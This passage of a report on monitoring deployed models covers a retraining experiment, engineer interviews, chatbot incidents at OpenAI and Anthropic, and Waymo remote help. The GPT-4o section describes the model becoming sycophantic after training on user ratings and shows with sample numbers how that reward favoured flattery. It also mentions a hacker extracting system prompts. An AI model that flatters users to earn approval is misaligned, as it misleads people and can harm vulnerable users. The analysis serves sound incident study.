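| B | 8,800 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8,800 − 3.5C |
| Do nothing | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8,000 |

B makes 200 more errors than A but saves the equivalent of 6.5 retrains. If one retrain counts as C errors, B beats A when 6.5C is more than 200, or when C is more than about 31. At C = 10, A scores 8,900 and B scores 8,765. At C = 100, B scores 8,450 and A scores 8,000. When C is more than about 229, even B's few actions count for more than the errors they prevent, so doing nothing is best.

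The experiments count every mistake equally. A hospital could not do that with a sepsis model, because missing a patient is far worse than a false alarm. Sadeghian and colleagues note that weighting mistakes differently might change which policy performs best.

### The test on 13 streams

Eight of the streams are public records, such as electricity prices, weather, flights and forest cover. Each has between about 18,000 and just over a million cases. The researchers made the other five by adding drift or corruption to real records at known points.

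The experiment compared the full procedure with six baselines. The first never responds, and the second retrains every 2,700 cases. The third retrains whenever the detector raises a flag and deploys the new model immediately. The fourth adds a canary to flag-triggered retraining. The fifth only issues alerts, and the sixth retrains at a flag only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

The 13 streams provide fewer than 13 independent tests, because 12 of them come from only five collections of data. The researchers also ran every canary policy 30 times on each stream, but those runs differ only in which cases the canary sent to the new model.

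### The main hypothesis failed

Sadeghian and colleagues expected the full procedure never to do meaningfully worse than the simpler policies, and to do much better when labels were scarce, retraining carried a high penalty or inputs were corrupt. The results did not support this. When a retrain carried the same penalty as one mistake, scheduled or flag-triggered retraining had the best score or tied for it on every stream. The full procedure had the fourth-best average rank among six policies, excluding the one that weighs penalties. The differences between its average rank and the others' were not statistically significant.

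On the forest records, the model got about 237,000 of 581,012 predictions right without updates, about 372,000 with the full procedure, and about 401,000 when it was retrained at every flag. Any policy that updated the model did far better than never updating it, but the full procedure's extra caution led to nearly 29,000 fewer correct predictions than retraining at every flag.

At that price, retraining is almost free, so there is little reason to avoid it. The full procedure did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat all three of scheduled retraining, flag-triggered retraining and doing nothing within the following ranges.

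| Stream | Cost of a retrain, in mistakes |
|---|---|
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover with gradual drift added | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices with abrupt drift added | 237 to 961 |
| Electricity prices with brief corruption, then abrupt drift | 41 to 1,013 |

Four other streams had no such range, and on the remaining five the answer depended on how the canary happened to divide the cases.

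These ranges leave out two of the stronger baselines. The policy that weighs the penalty for retraining against its benefit beat the full procedure on 10 of 13 streams when a retrain counted as up to 10 mistakes. It lost on five streams when a retrain counted as 1,000 mistakes, partly because it estimated the benefit so cautiously that it almost stopped retraining. When a retrain counted as 200 mistakes, flag-triggered retraining with a canary had a slightly better average rank than the full procedure, but that ranking was not statistically significant.

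Whether real retraining costs fall within these ranges depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a retrain takes $500 of computing and staff time. If a wrong prediction costs $1, a retrain costs as much as 500 mistakes, which is inside all four ranges. If a wrong prediction costs $20, it costs as much as only 25 mistakes, and frequent retraining would do better. Sadeghian and colleagues have no figures from working systems to show which situation is more common.

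The spacing of changes also mattered. The procedure did well on a stream of insect sensor readings where abrupt changes came at least 25,497 cases apart, which left ample time for its cycle of about 6,400 cases. When weather data switched back and forth every 2,253 cases, the procedure usually did slightly worse than never responding. This pattern is based on seven streams, and one of the favourable results reversed when the researchers used a different kind of model.

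### The canary rejected too many good models

Removing the canary from the full procedure improved the score on 11 of 13 streams when each retrain counted as one mistake. Removing it also eliminated every rollback, since the software rolls back only during a canary. Adding a canary to flag-triggered retraining lowered the score on 11 streams and raised it on one.

That canary rejected up to 57 new models per run on the forest streams, and many of them would have helped. A test on 600 cases can reliably detect a difference of roughly two to three percentage points. Detecting a one-point difference takes thousands of cases, and the next 10,000 cases may differ from those tested anyway.

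Canaries may still be useful in other settings. In this test, the worst a bad version could do was give wrong answers on a sorting task until the next update, and most new models were improvements. A chatbot update that encourages one user's delusions may do harm that better answers for other users can't offset.

Rollback also failed at the task it was meant for. On the stream with subtle corruption, the software finished about 26,000 points behind flag-triggered retraining, even though in 22 of 30 runs it rolled back at least one poor model after the corruption began. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute this partly to training on too few cases, since their software retrains as soon as 70% of the labels are in. They also blame a model type poorly suited to the flight data.

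The design of this stream probably favoured retraining as well. The corruption never ended, so a model retrained on the faulty inputs kept receiving them. The courier firm's retrained model failed only after an engineer repaired the feed, and this experiment included no such repair.

The flexible hold gave a clearer benefit on a stream that Sadeghian and colleagues built with a spell of corruption, then 500 clean cases, then real drift. In all 30 runs, the hold ended 146 cases before the drift, while a fixed pause of 5,000 cases was still in force when the drift began. Accuracy was 4.5 percentage points higher with the flexible hold. They built this stream after their planned test had shown no difference, so the result shows only that such situations can exist.

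### Alerts that nobody answers

An alert in this experiment is a log entry that carries a score penalty. No person receives it, so nobody finds a broken feed or decides that the detector was wrong. On the forest records, the policy that only issued alerts logged about 460 of them, judging by the difference in scores. It got exactly as many predictions right as the policy that did nothing, and it ranked last because of the penalties for its alerts.

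The results therefore can't show whether alerting a person is worthwhile. They also can't show the effect of the software's own use of alerts, because Sadeghian and colleagues planned a test without alerts but did not run it. Before the added drift or corruption began, the full procedure retrained between one eighth and about one third as often as flag-triggered retraining did. But it delayed retraining because it required labels and a loss of accuracy first, and the alerts only recorded those delays.

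A small addition to the formula would let it count the benefit of a person's work. Suppose an engineer who receives an alert finds a real fault one time in ten, and fixing it prevents 200 mistakes. Each alert then prevents 20 mistakes on average. If a retrain counts as 100 mistakes in the formula, an alert counts as 5, so the benefit of an alert is four times the penalty for sending it. If the engineer has stopped reading most alerts and catches only one fault per hundred alerts, each alert prevents 2 mistakes on average, which is less than the penalty of 5, so it isn't worth sending.

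The formula also applies the same penalty to the hundredth alert of the week as to the first, so it leaves out alert fatigue. On streams with recurring drift, the full procedure issued about 49 alerts per 100,000 predictions. At that rate, a bank that scored 100,000 payments a day would get about 49 alerts daily, and someone would have to decide which ones mattered.

Sadeghian and colleagues recommend keeping a person in the escalation path for credit, healthcare and fraud. They point out that an automatic rollback could, without anyone noticing, restore a model that had been replaced because of known faults. The advice is sensible, but their experiment did not test it.

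### What engineers do with alerts

In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues report interviews with 18 engineers who maintain deployed models, including those used in chatbots, driverless cars and financial systems. The same researchers first reported the interviews in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), so they are at least four years old. Sadeghian and colleagues cite the 2024 study as evidence that engineers routinely alert people and restore earlier models. The interviews support this, but the engineers also described work that the experiment leaves out.

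Some engineers retrained every hour and others every few months, and none described a scientific way of choosing the interval. One called the choice "finger to the wind". Another team retrained daily so that a model was never more than a day out of date. The experiment suggests that this is a reasonable habit where retraining takes few resources. Daily retraining is harder where labels arrive late, and one engineer said feedback always took at least two weeks.

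Many of the companies released new versions in stages, usually one to four. Engineers looked at the results and approved each move to the next stage themselves, rather than leaving the decision to software. They also consulted product managers and other colleagues about what counted as an improvement. One team fully released a new version only if significantly more people subscribed to the product.

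Six of the engineers described being on call, usually for one or two weeks at a time, with responsibility for a particular model. One estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. New staff at another company found their first shifts so confusing that they shadowed a colleague until they knew the usual patterns. Experienced engineers preferred to see all the alerts and filter them themselves, because they could learn something about the system even from a false alarm.

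One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that nobody knew where to set the thresholds for alerts. The experiment by Sadeghian and colleagues suggests why. They tested 21 changes, each to a single setting, and 10 of them helped on one group of streams and hurt on another. Sending 10% of cases to the canary instead of 20% gained about 12,400 points on a stream with corrupted flight data and lost about 2,900 on a stream of electricity prices. An engineer who copies another company's settings could therefore make things worse. Staff turnover makes the problem harder, because a new engineer may not know why the last one chose a limit.

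The same complaints appear among larger groups in a 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, which draws on eight interview studies with 126 participants and seven surveys with 720. They found that engineers still receive many false or badly prioritised alerts, and that adding monitors often creates more work without improving the response.

Engineers also commonly added rules to deal with model errors, a response that is not among the experiment's four. When a model kept misidentifying Egypt's president because people spell his name in many ways, an engineer added a rule to catch the name. Retraining would have meant relabelling all the training data. Another team blocked its chatbot from suggesting any reply that contained a time, since the model might invent a shop's opening hours. Such rules work quickly, but they accumulate, and one engineer said removing them was too risky even after the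 model had improved. Five engineers kept an older or simpler model ready as a fallback.

Diagnosis depended heavily on what people knew. One engineer noticed that data meant to cover 50 states contained only 40, and then had to find out why. Another described a code change that swapped two variables. The model's training accuracy was high, and the team found the mistake only because a colleague happened to read the code. No combination of retraining, alerts and rollbacks in the experiment could have caught it.

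Unlike Michigan's nurses, the on-call engineers who received a warning could often change the system. Users could reach them too, since a complaint led to a ticket just as a software failure did. But more than half of the engineers described a shared queue of faults that was often longer than they could clear. One engineer looked into the queue only when the mistakes were systematic and affected many customers, so a single user who reported a wrong answer might wait a long time for anyone to investigate.

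## Chatbot updates whose faults users noticed

A fault in a popular chatbot can reach thousands of people within hours, and some of them will complain. Three times between April 2025 and April 2026, a company changed its chatbot, users objected that the answers had become worse, and the company undid or repaired the change. The first case involved OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the other two involved Anthropic's Claude. Each company both provides and deploys its chatbot, so it can repair a fault itself, which Michigan's hospital could not do.

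Both companies later published accounts of what had gone wrong. By their dates, the faults lasted between four days and nearly five weeks.

| Product | Fault | Began | Fix or rollback | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | New version flattered users | 24 April 2025 | 28–29 April | 4–5 |
| Claude | Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude | Stray foreign characters and code errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
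| Claude | Software sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | 26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | 9–17 |
| Claude Code | Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code | Model kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code | Strict limits on length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

### ChatGPT starts to flatter its users

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks done before the release. Automated tests scored the model on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests looked mainly for ways a malicious user could do harm. Experienced staff chatted with the model to judge how it behaved, which the company calls a "vibe check". In an A/B test, a small number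 of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings and how they used it.

The automated results looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. However, some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the case describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI weighed the good results against a few testers' impressions and released the update.

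Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. The example is from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday concluded that there was a problem with the model's behavior.

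Late on Sunday night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with the user's words. Engineers can rewrite these instructions without retraining the model, so the change served as a stopgap. On Monday they began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

The model's old instructions may have contributed to the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the instructions before and after the rollback. In his copy, the earlier version told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". If the copy is genuine, OpenAI had instructed the model to show some of the agreeable behaviour it later had to remove. OpenAI's own explanation focuses on how it trained the model.

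### How a thumbs-up can train a flatterer

OpenAI adjusts its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and helpful. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

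A small weight on such ratings can change which answer wins. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on expected user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, the candid reply wins. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the scores become:

Candid: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

Flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

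Training would now favour flattery, even though the main signal still counts for more than twice as much as the ratings. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes something similar happened. In what it called an early assessment, it wrote that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. Employees also told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but their evidence comes from the same internal investigation.

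The ratings also weakened the A/B test as a check. If a company trains a model to earn approval and then tests whether users approve, a flattering model should do well. A canary release would have the same weakness if user approval decided whether the new version stayed.

User feedback therefore helped cause the fault and also raised the alarm. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about a single answer, perhaps one that had just praised their idea, whereas the public complaints came from people who had noticed a pattern and found it absurd. OpenAI said in its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had concentrated too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

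In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment with the same title as OpenAI's second account, the software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. OpenAI largely agrees, and has promised to treat behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. This is reasonable for a product with 500 million weekly users, but it is hard to know how often the company should defer to its testers, because OpenAI has not published how many earlier updates also felt wrong to someone and turned out to be fine.

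### What OpenAI's employees told reporters

The Times investigation broadly supports OpenAI's account but differs on how much the company knew. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. If they are right, the testers had identified the fault, and the failure was the decision to launch anyway. Four employees also said that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily with the new version, which gave the company a commercial reason to prefer it.

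The rollback was also less complete than OpenAI's description suggested. OpenAI told users they now had a version with "more balanced" behaviour, but that version dated from late March and was among "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly described as too sycophantic. According to the Times, the company didn't want to go back further because it would lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Rolling back to an older version also brings back any milder form of the fault which that version had.

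Altman and other company leaders had received an earlier warning in March, in a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to several senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. The senders were delighted with ChatGPT, so a system that monitored only complaints would have missed their emails.

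At the time, OpenAI's investigators looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not searching conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't attribute these cases to the April update, which was in use for less than a week. But the cases do show why a company can't rely on users to report a chatbot that agrees with them too readily, since someone who believes the chatbot's praise has no reason to press thumbs-down.

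### Three bugs in Claude at once

In early August 2025, some Claude users began reporting worse answers. Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the complaints it normally receives, and opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the worse answers to three bugs in the systems that run the model, rather than to any change in the model itself.

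The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread work across servers unintentionally sent many more ordinary requests to the long-input servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4's requests went to the wrong servers.

The routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up messages sent there too. One person could have repeated problems while a colleague had none. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

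A faulty server setting on 25 August caused the second bug. A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who wrote in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and a programmer might get code with obvious errors.

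The third bug's history went back further, to December 2024, when engineers found that their software for one type of chip sometimes dropped the most probable token, so they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a different bug in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could also change the outcome.

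Anthropic tested its models on benchmarks and released changes to small canary groups first, but its evaluations did not pick up the decline that users were reporting. According to the company, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can make one partway through a task and still pass a test of the final result, and random variation in test scores made a modest decline hard to see. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service to catch faults such as the routing error. Testing a correctly configured server can't show that customers' requests are going to a different one.

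Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users' privacy, but it meant engineers could read an angry post online without being able to examine the conversation behind it. Users who pressed thumbs-down or used the reporting command in Claude Code gave engineers more information.

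Anthropic reversed the faulty server setting on 2 September. It released the routing fix on 4 September, but the fix didn't reach all of the company's own platform until 16 September. It also removed the third bug from one model, Haiku 3.5, on 4 September. Users then reported problems with another model, Opus 3, that matched this bug, and the company removed it from that model on 12 September.

In late August, Anthropic told users that Claude Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours. Willison quoted the notice and described the incident as genuine degradation. On 9 September, five weeks after the routing bug began, Anthropic published *Model output quality* (2025), which listed two bugs as resolved, and thanked the community for detailed reports. Three days later, the company added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug. It published the full explanation on 17 September.

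### Why complaints are a slow alarm

A hypothetical example shows why the first weeks were difficult. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 5% of faulty ones. If a share *f* of answers is faulty, the complaint rate is 1% + 4% × *f*. The rate rises from 1% to only 1.032% when 0.8% of answers are faulty, and to 1.64% when 16% are.

To tell such a rise from chance, the company can use the same rule as the control chart for sepsis alerts, and investigate when complaints exceed their usual number by three standard deviations. Among *n* normal answers, the number of complaints has a standard deviation of √(n × 0.01 × 0.99), if each answer draws a complaint independently. The fault adds n × 0.04 × *f* complaints on average. The expected increase therefore reaches the limit when

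n × 0.04 × f = 3 × √(n × 0.0099)

which gives

n = 9 × 0.0099 ÷ (0.04 × f)² ≈ 55.7 ÷ f²

| Share of answers that are faulty | Answers needed | Usual complaints | Extra complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | about 870,000 | 8,700 | 278 |
| 16% | about 2,200 | 22 | 14 |

The faulty share is 20 times larger in the second row, so the company needs only 1/400 as many answers, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the share. Even with that many answers, random variation would leave the count below the limit about half the time. To be nearly certain of a signal, the company would need roughly three times as many.

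A service with millions of users can produce 870,000 answers quickly, so sample size alone doesn't explain a delay of weeks. The larger problem is that the normal complaint rate varies. People may complain more after a price rise or when a rival releases a better model. If the rate on ordinary days moves between 0.9% and 1.1%, an increase to 1.64% will stand out, but an increase to 1.032% will not, however many answers the company collects. This fits Anthropic's experience of seeing negative reports jump on 29 August, the day the routing bug spread.

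Even then, the company did not immediately connect the jump to that day's routine change in server traffic. It had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. Sorting complaints by the server that gave each answer could have helped a great deal. In the example, 300 misrouted answers would draw about 15 complaints, compared with three for 300 normal ones. Engineers could make this comparison without reading anyone's conversation, as long as each complaint was logged with its server.

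Software detects outright failures much faster. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began returning errors at 17:23 UTC. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) includes a public notice posted six minutes later, and the errors ended within two hours. Users also report such failures quickly. During an outage on 29 September 2026, Anthropic opened its investigation at 14:21 UTC, and 26 minutes later the outage-tracking website Downdetector had more than 11,000 user reports, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Outage*.

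Complaints are also a poor guide when people enjoy the fault. If 1% of ordinary answers drew complaints but only 0.5% of flattering ones did, a chatbot that started flattering users in 16% of its answers would lower its total complaint rate from 1% to 0.92%, and an engineer watching the chart would think the product had improved.

The reverse happened in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a non-profit group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users complained it was cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research on users who grieved when a companion chatbot's personality changed. A company that treats every surge of complaints as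 evidence of a fault might reverse a change that fixed one.

### Claude Code gets worse in three ways

In spring 2026, Anthropic received another wave of complaints, this time about Claude Code, which programmers use to write and edit software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the complaints to three changes in the product built around the model. Programmers who connected their own software directly to the model through an API were unaffected.

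Anthropic made the first change on 4 March, when it set Claude's default effort level to medium. The effort level controls how much reasoning Claude writes out before it acts. Some users had told Anthropic that at high effort they waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Anthropic explained its reasons for the change in a message inside the product.

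Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, perhaps because they liked the faster answers or never noticed the setting. On 7 April the company restored the higher default and called its earlier choice "the wrong tradeoff". As with ChatGPT, user feedback had led to the change and then helped to reverse it. This case is harder to call a malfunction, because the software did what Anthropic intended.

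The second change contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, Claude Code had to reprocess the whole conversation, which was slow and used up more of the user's allowance. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a feature to reduce this work by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the software deleted it at every later turn of the session. Claude still had a record of its actions but not the reasoning behind them, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also caused more reprocessing, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran out of their allowance early.

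Several human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce inside the company. One existed only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

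On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a model that tended to write at length. To shorten its responses, the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing the prompt's instructions one at a time, and found that the length limit lowered performance by 3% on one test. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

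Each change affected different users at different times. Someone who complained in late March might have had the lower effort setting, the memory bug or both. Anthropic had started looking into reports in early March but, as with the bugs of August 2025, found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

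On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 session files from Anthropic's Claude Code, containing 234,760 actions by the model. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before studying it. Such an analysis is harder to dismiss than a low rating or a complaint because other people can check its method and compare its results with their own files.

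Anthropic's account did not fully settle the cause of the decline. VentureBeat reports that Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, replying on Hacker News, pointed to a February update that hid Claude's reasoning from the screen, and said it did not change how much Claude reasoned. If he is right, hiding the reasoning could by itself have lowered any estimate that relied on visible reasoning. InfoQ concludes that the symptoms Laurenzo described closely match the three causes Anthropic gave, although the company's account does not confirm every claim she made.

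Other measurements are less useful for checking the company's account. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and around 30% for OpenAI's models. These figures do not track Claude Code through March and April. Dave Kennedy, who heads the security company TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% fall in code quality. That figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 3% because it combines defects, security problems and completed tasks.

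Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, described the complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its full explanation. In her later article, Nolan writes that Anthropic's early communications implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely responsible. Some users said the company had "gaslit" them. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent and said it had documented the technical causes in full. Both accounts can be true, because they may describe different dates. The explanation of 23 April is detailed, but by then users had spent weeks wondering whether the fault lay in their own work.

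Many also suspected that Anthropic had reduced quality to save scarce computing power. The company acknowledged that demand had strained its systems, but said it never deliberately degrades its models. Outside evidence can't settle whether the suspicion was right. The first two changes reduced, or were meant to reduce, how much computing users consumed, and Anthropic presented them as ways to shorten waits and make allowances last longer.

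### What the promises of 2025 covered

After the bugs of 2025, Anthropic had promised three improvements. The events of spring 2026 tested each of them.

| Promise in September 2025 | What happened in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones | Tests before the 16 April release missed a loss that a broader set later found |
| Continuous quality tests on the live service | Anthropic quickly ruled out its servers, but the faults were in Claude Code |
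| Better tools for investigating users' reports | Engineers took more than a week to find the cause of the memory bug |

The measures Anthropic had promised were designed mainly to catch faults in the servers that run the model, and they may have helped it check those servers quickly in 2026. The new faults came from a default setting, a memory feature and a line of instructions, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic had broken its promises. Even continuous testing of a model can miss a fault in the software that controls what the model receives.

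The length-limit failure is harder to excuse. Engineers had time to test the change, and a suitable test existed, since they found the drop once they used a broader set of tests. Anthropic has promised to run a similarly broad set for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans longer trial periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable, and wants more staff to use the same version as the public. That last step addresses the memory bug, since employees can't notice a fault that doesn't appear in the version they use.

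Anthropic's mistake over the default effort setting was to misjudge how much users would mind a small loss of capability. Its tests had already detected the loss, so better testing would not have prevented the mistake. Priyadarshini (2026), in *OpenAI patches ChatGPT desktop after user backlash over its recent redesign*, describes a similar reversal that July. OpenAI had redesigned its desktop program and, after complaints, restored users' conversation history and made it easier to switch between modes. The fault was in the interface rather than the model, but OpenAI also learned what users would reject only after the release.

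### What users knew and what they could do

The users in all three cases knew they were using an AI system and could report a bad answer to the company that made it. Anthropic thanked users in both of its accounts, and said that people who used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples had allowed it to find and fix the faults of 2026.

A programmer could raise the effort setting, and a ChatGPT user could write personal instructions asking for blunter answers, but only the provider could repair the memory bug or restore an earlier version for everyone. Users therefore depended on how quickly the provider took their reports seriously.

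Users also often didn't know what had changed. OpenAI admitted that it had not properly announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes gave too little information. It promised to explain even small updates in future, including their known limitations. Anthropic told Claude Code users about the lower effort setting, but a commenter quoted by InfoQ complained that companies change system prompts without telling anyone. A user who knows the date of a change can compare answers from before and after it and write a more useful report.

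Feedback buttons work best when a person reads the model's output. Another commenter quoted by InfoQ noted that a person working with Claude Code can see a drop in quality and correct it, while in an automated process the error may stay hidden until three tasks later. Kennedy worried that inexperienced programmers might put faulty code into use without recognising the defects. The people who then rely on that software may not know that an AI system wrote any of it, and they have no feedback button for reporting its faults.

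## Driverless cars that ask people for help

A driverless taxi can raise some problems itself by sending a question to a remote worker when its software can't decide what to do, whereas a chatbot's user has to notice a bad answer before reporting it. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, runs about 3,000 such taxis in the United States and builds the software that drives them, so it is both provider and deployer. Two failures in late 2025 tested its arrangements for escalating problems. During a power cut in San Francisco, the cars sent more questions than the staff could answer promptly. In Atlanta and Austin, cars illegally passed stopped school buses, and a television station and a school district made the problem public.

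### What a remote worker can do

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car reaching roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern. The software may send a remote worker a question about which lane the cones close. The worker can view live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D image of what the software has detected, and can rewind the recording. The worker may then answer the question, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

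The software stays in control of the driving. It keeps reading its sensors while it waits for advice, and may drive on before it gets any if the scene clears. It can also reject the advice or stop the car. If the car can't get going again, Waymo may have to send roadside staff to collect it.

A car's request for help acts as a small failure alert. But remote workers only respond to requests and do not watch the cars continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If the software rates a wrong decision as high-confidence and so does not ask for help, no remote worker is likely to see the mistake in time.

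In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 workers on duty worldwide at any time to help its cars, or one for every 43 cars. They include a US-based team that deals with emergency services and the aftermath of crashes. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay between car and worker at 0.15 seconds for US centres and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. These figures exclude the time a worker takes to look and answer, and any time the request spends in a queue.

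In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman (2026) disputes a statement on Waymo's help pages that a car in autonomous mode is responsible for its own driving at all times. He argues that a car that has called a person for help is not really in autonomous mode. Koopman and Waymo agree that nobody steers the car remotely, but they disagree about who is responsible when the software acts on a person's wrong answer.

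Remote help also has physical limits. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026 until a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm before the car crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

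The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state bodies that license robotaxis, that they had no notable trouble in the first hours, but they did have trouble that evening. The times below come from Waymo's filing and from *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) by the San Francisco Chronicle, which obtained the mayor's text messages.

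| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed their usual number |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive texts the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear |

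Some cars waited at junctions for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes. A spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 Waymo cars had entered the affected area, so each stopped about twice on average. Some news reports mistakenly counted each stoppage as a separate car. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

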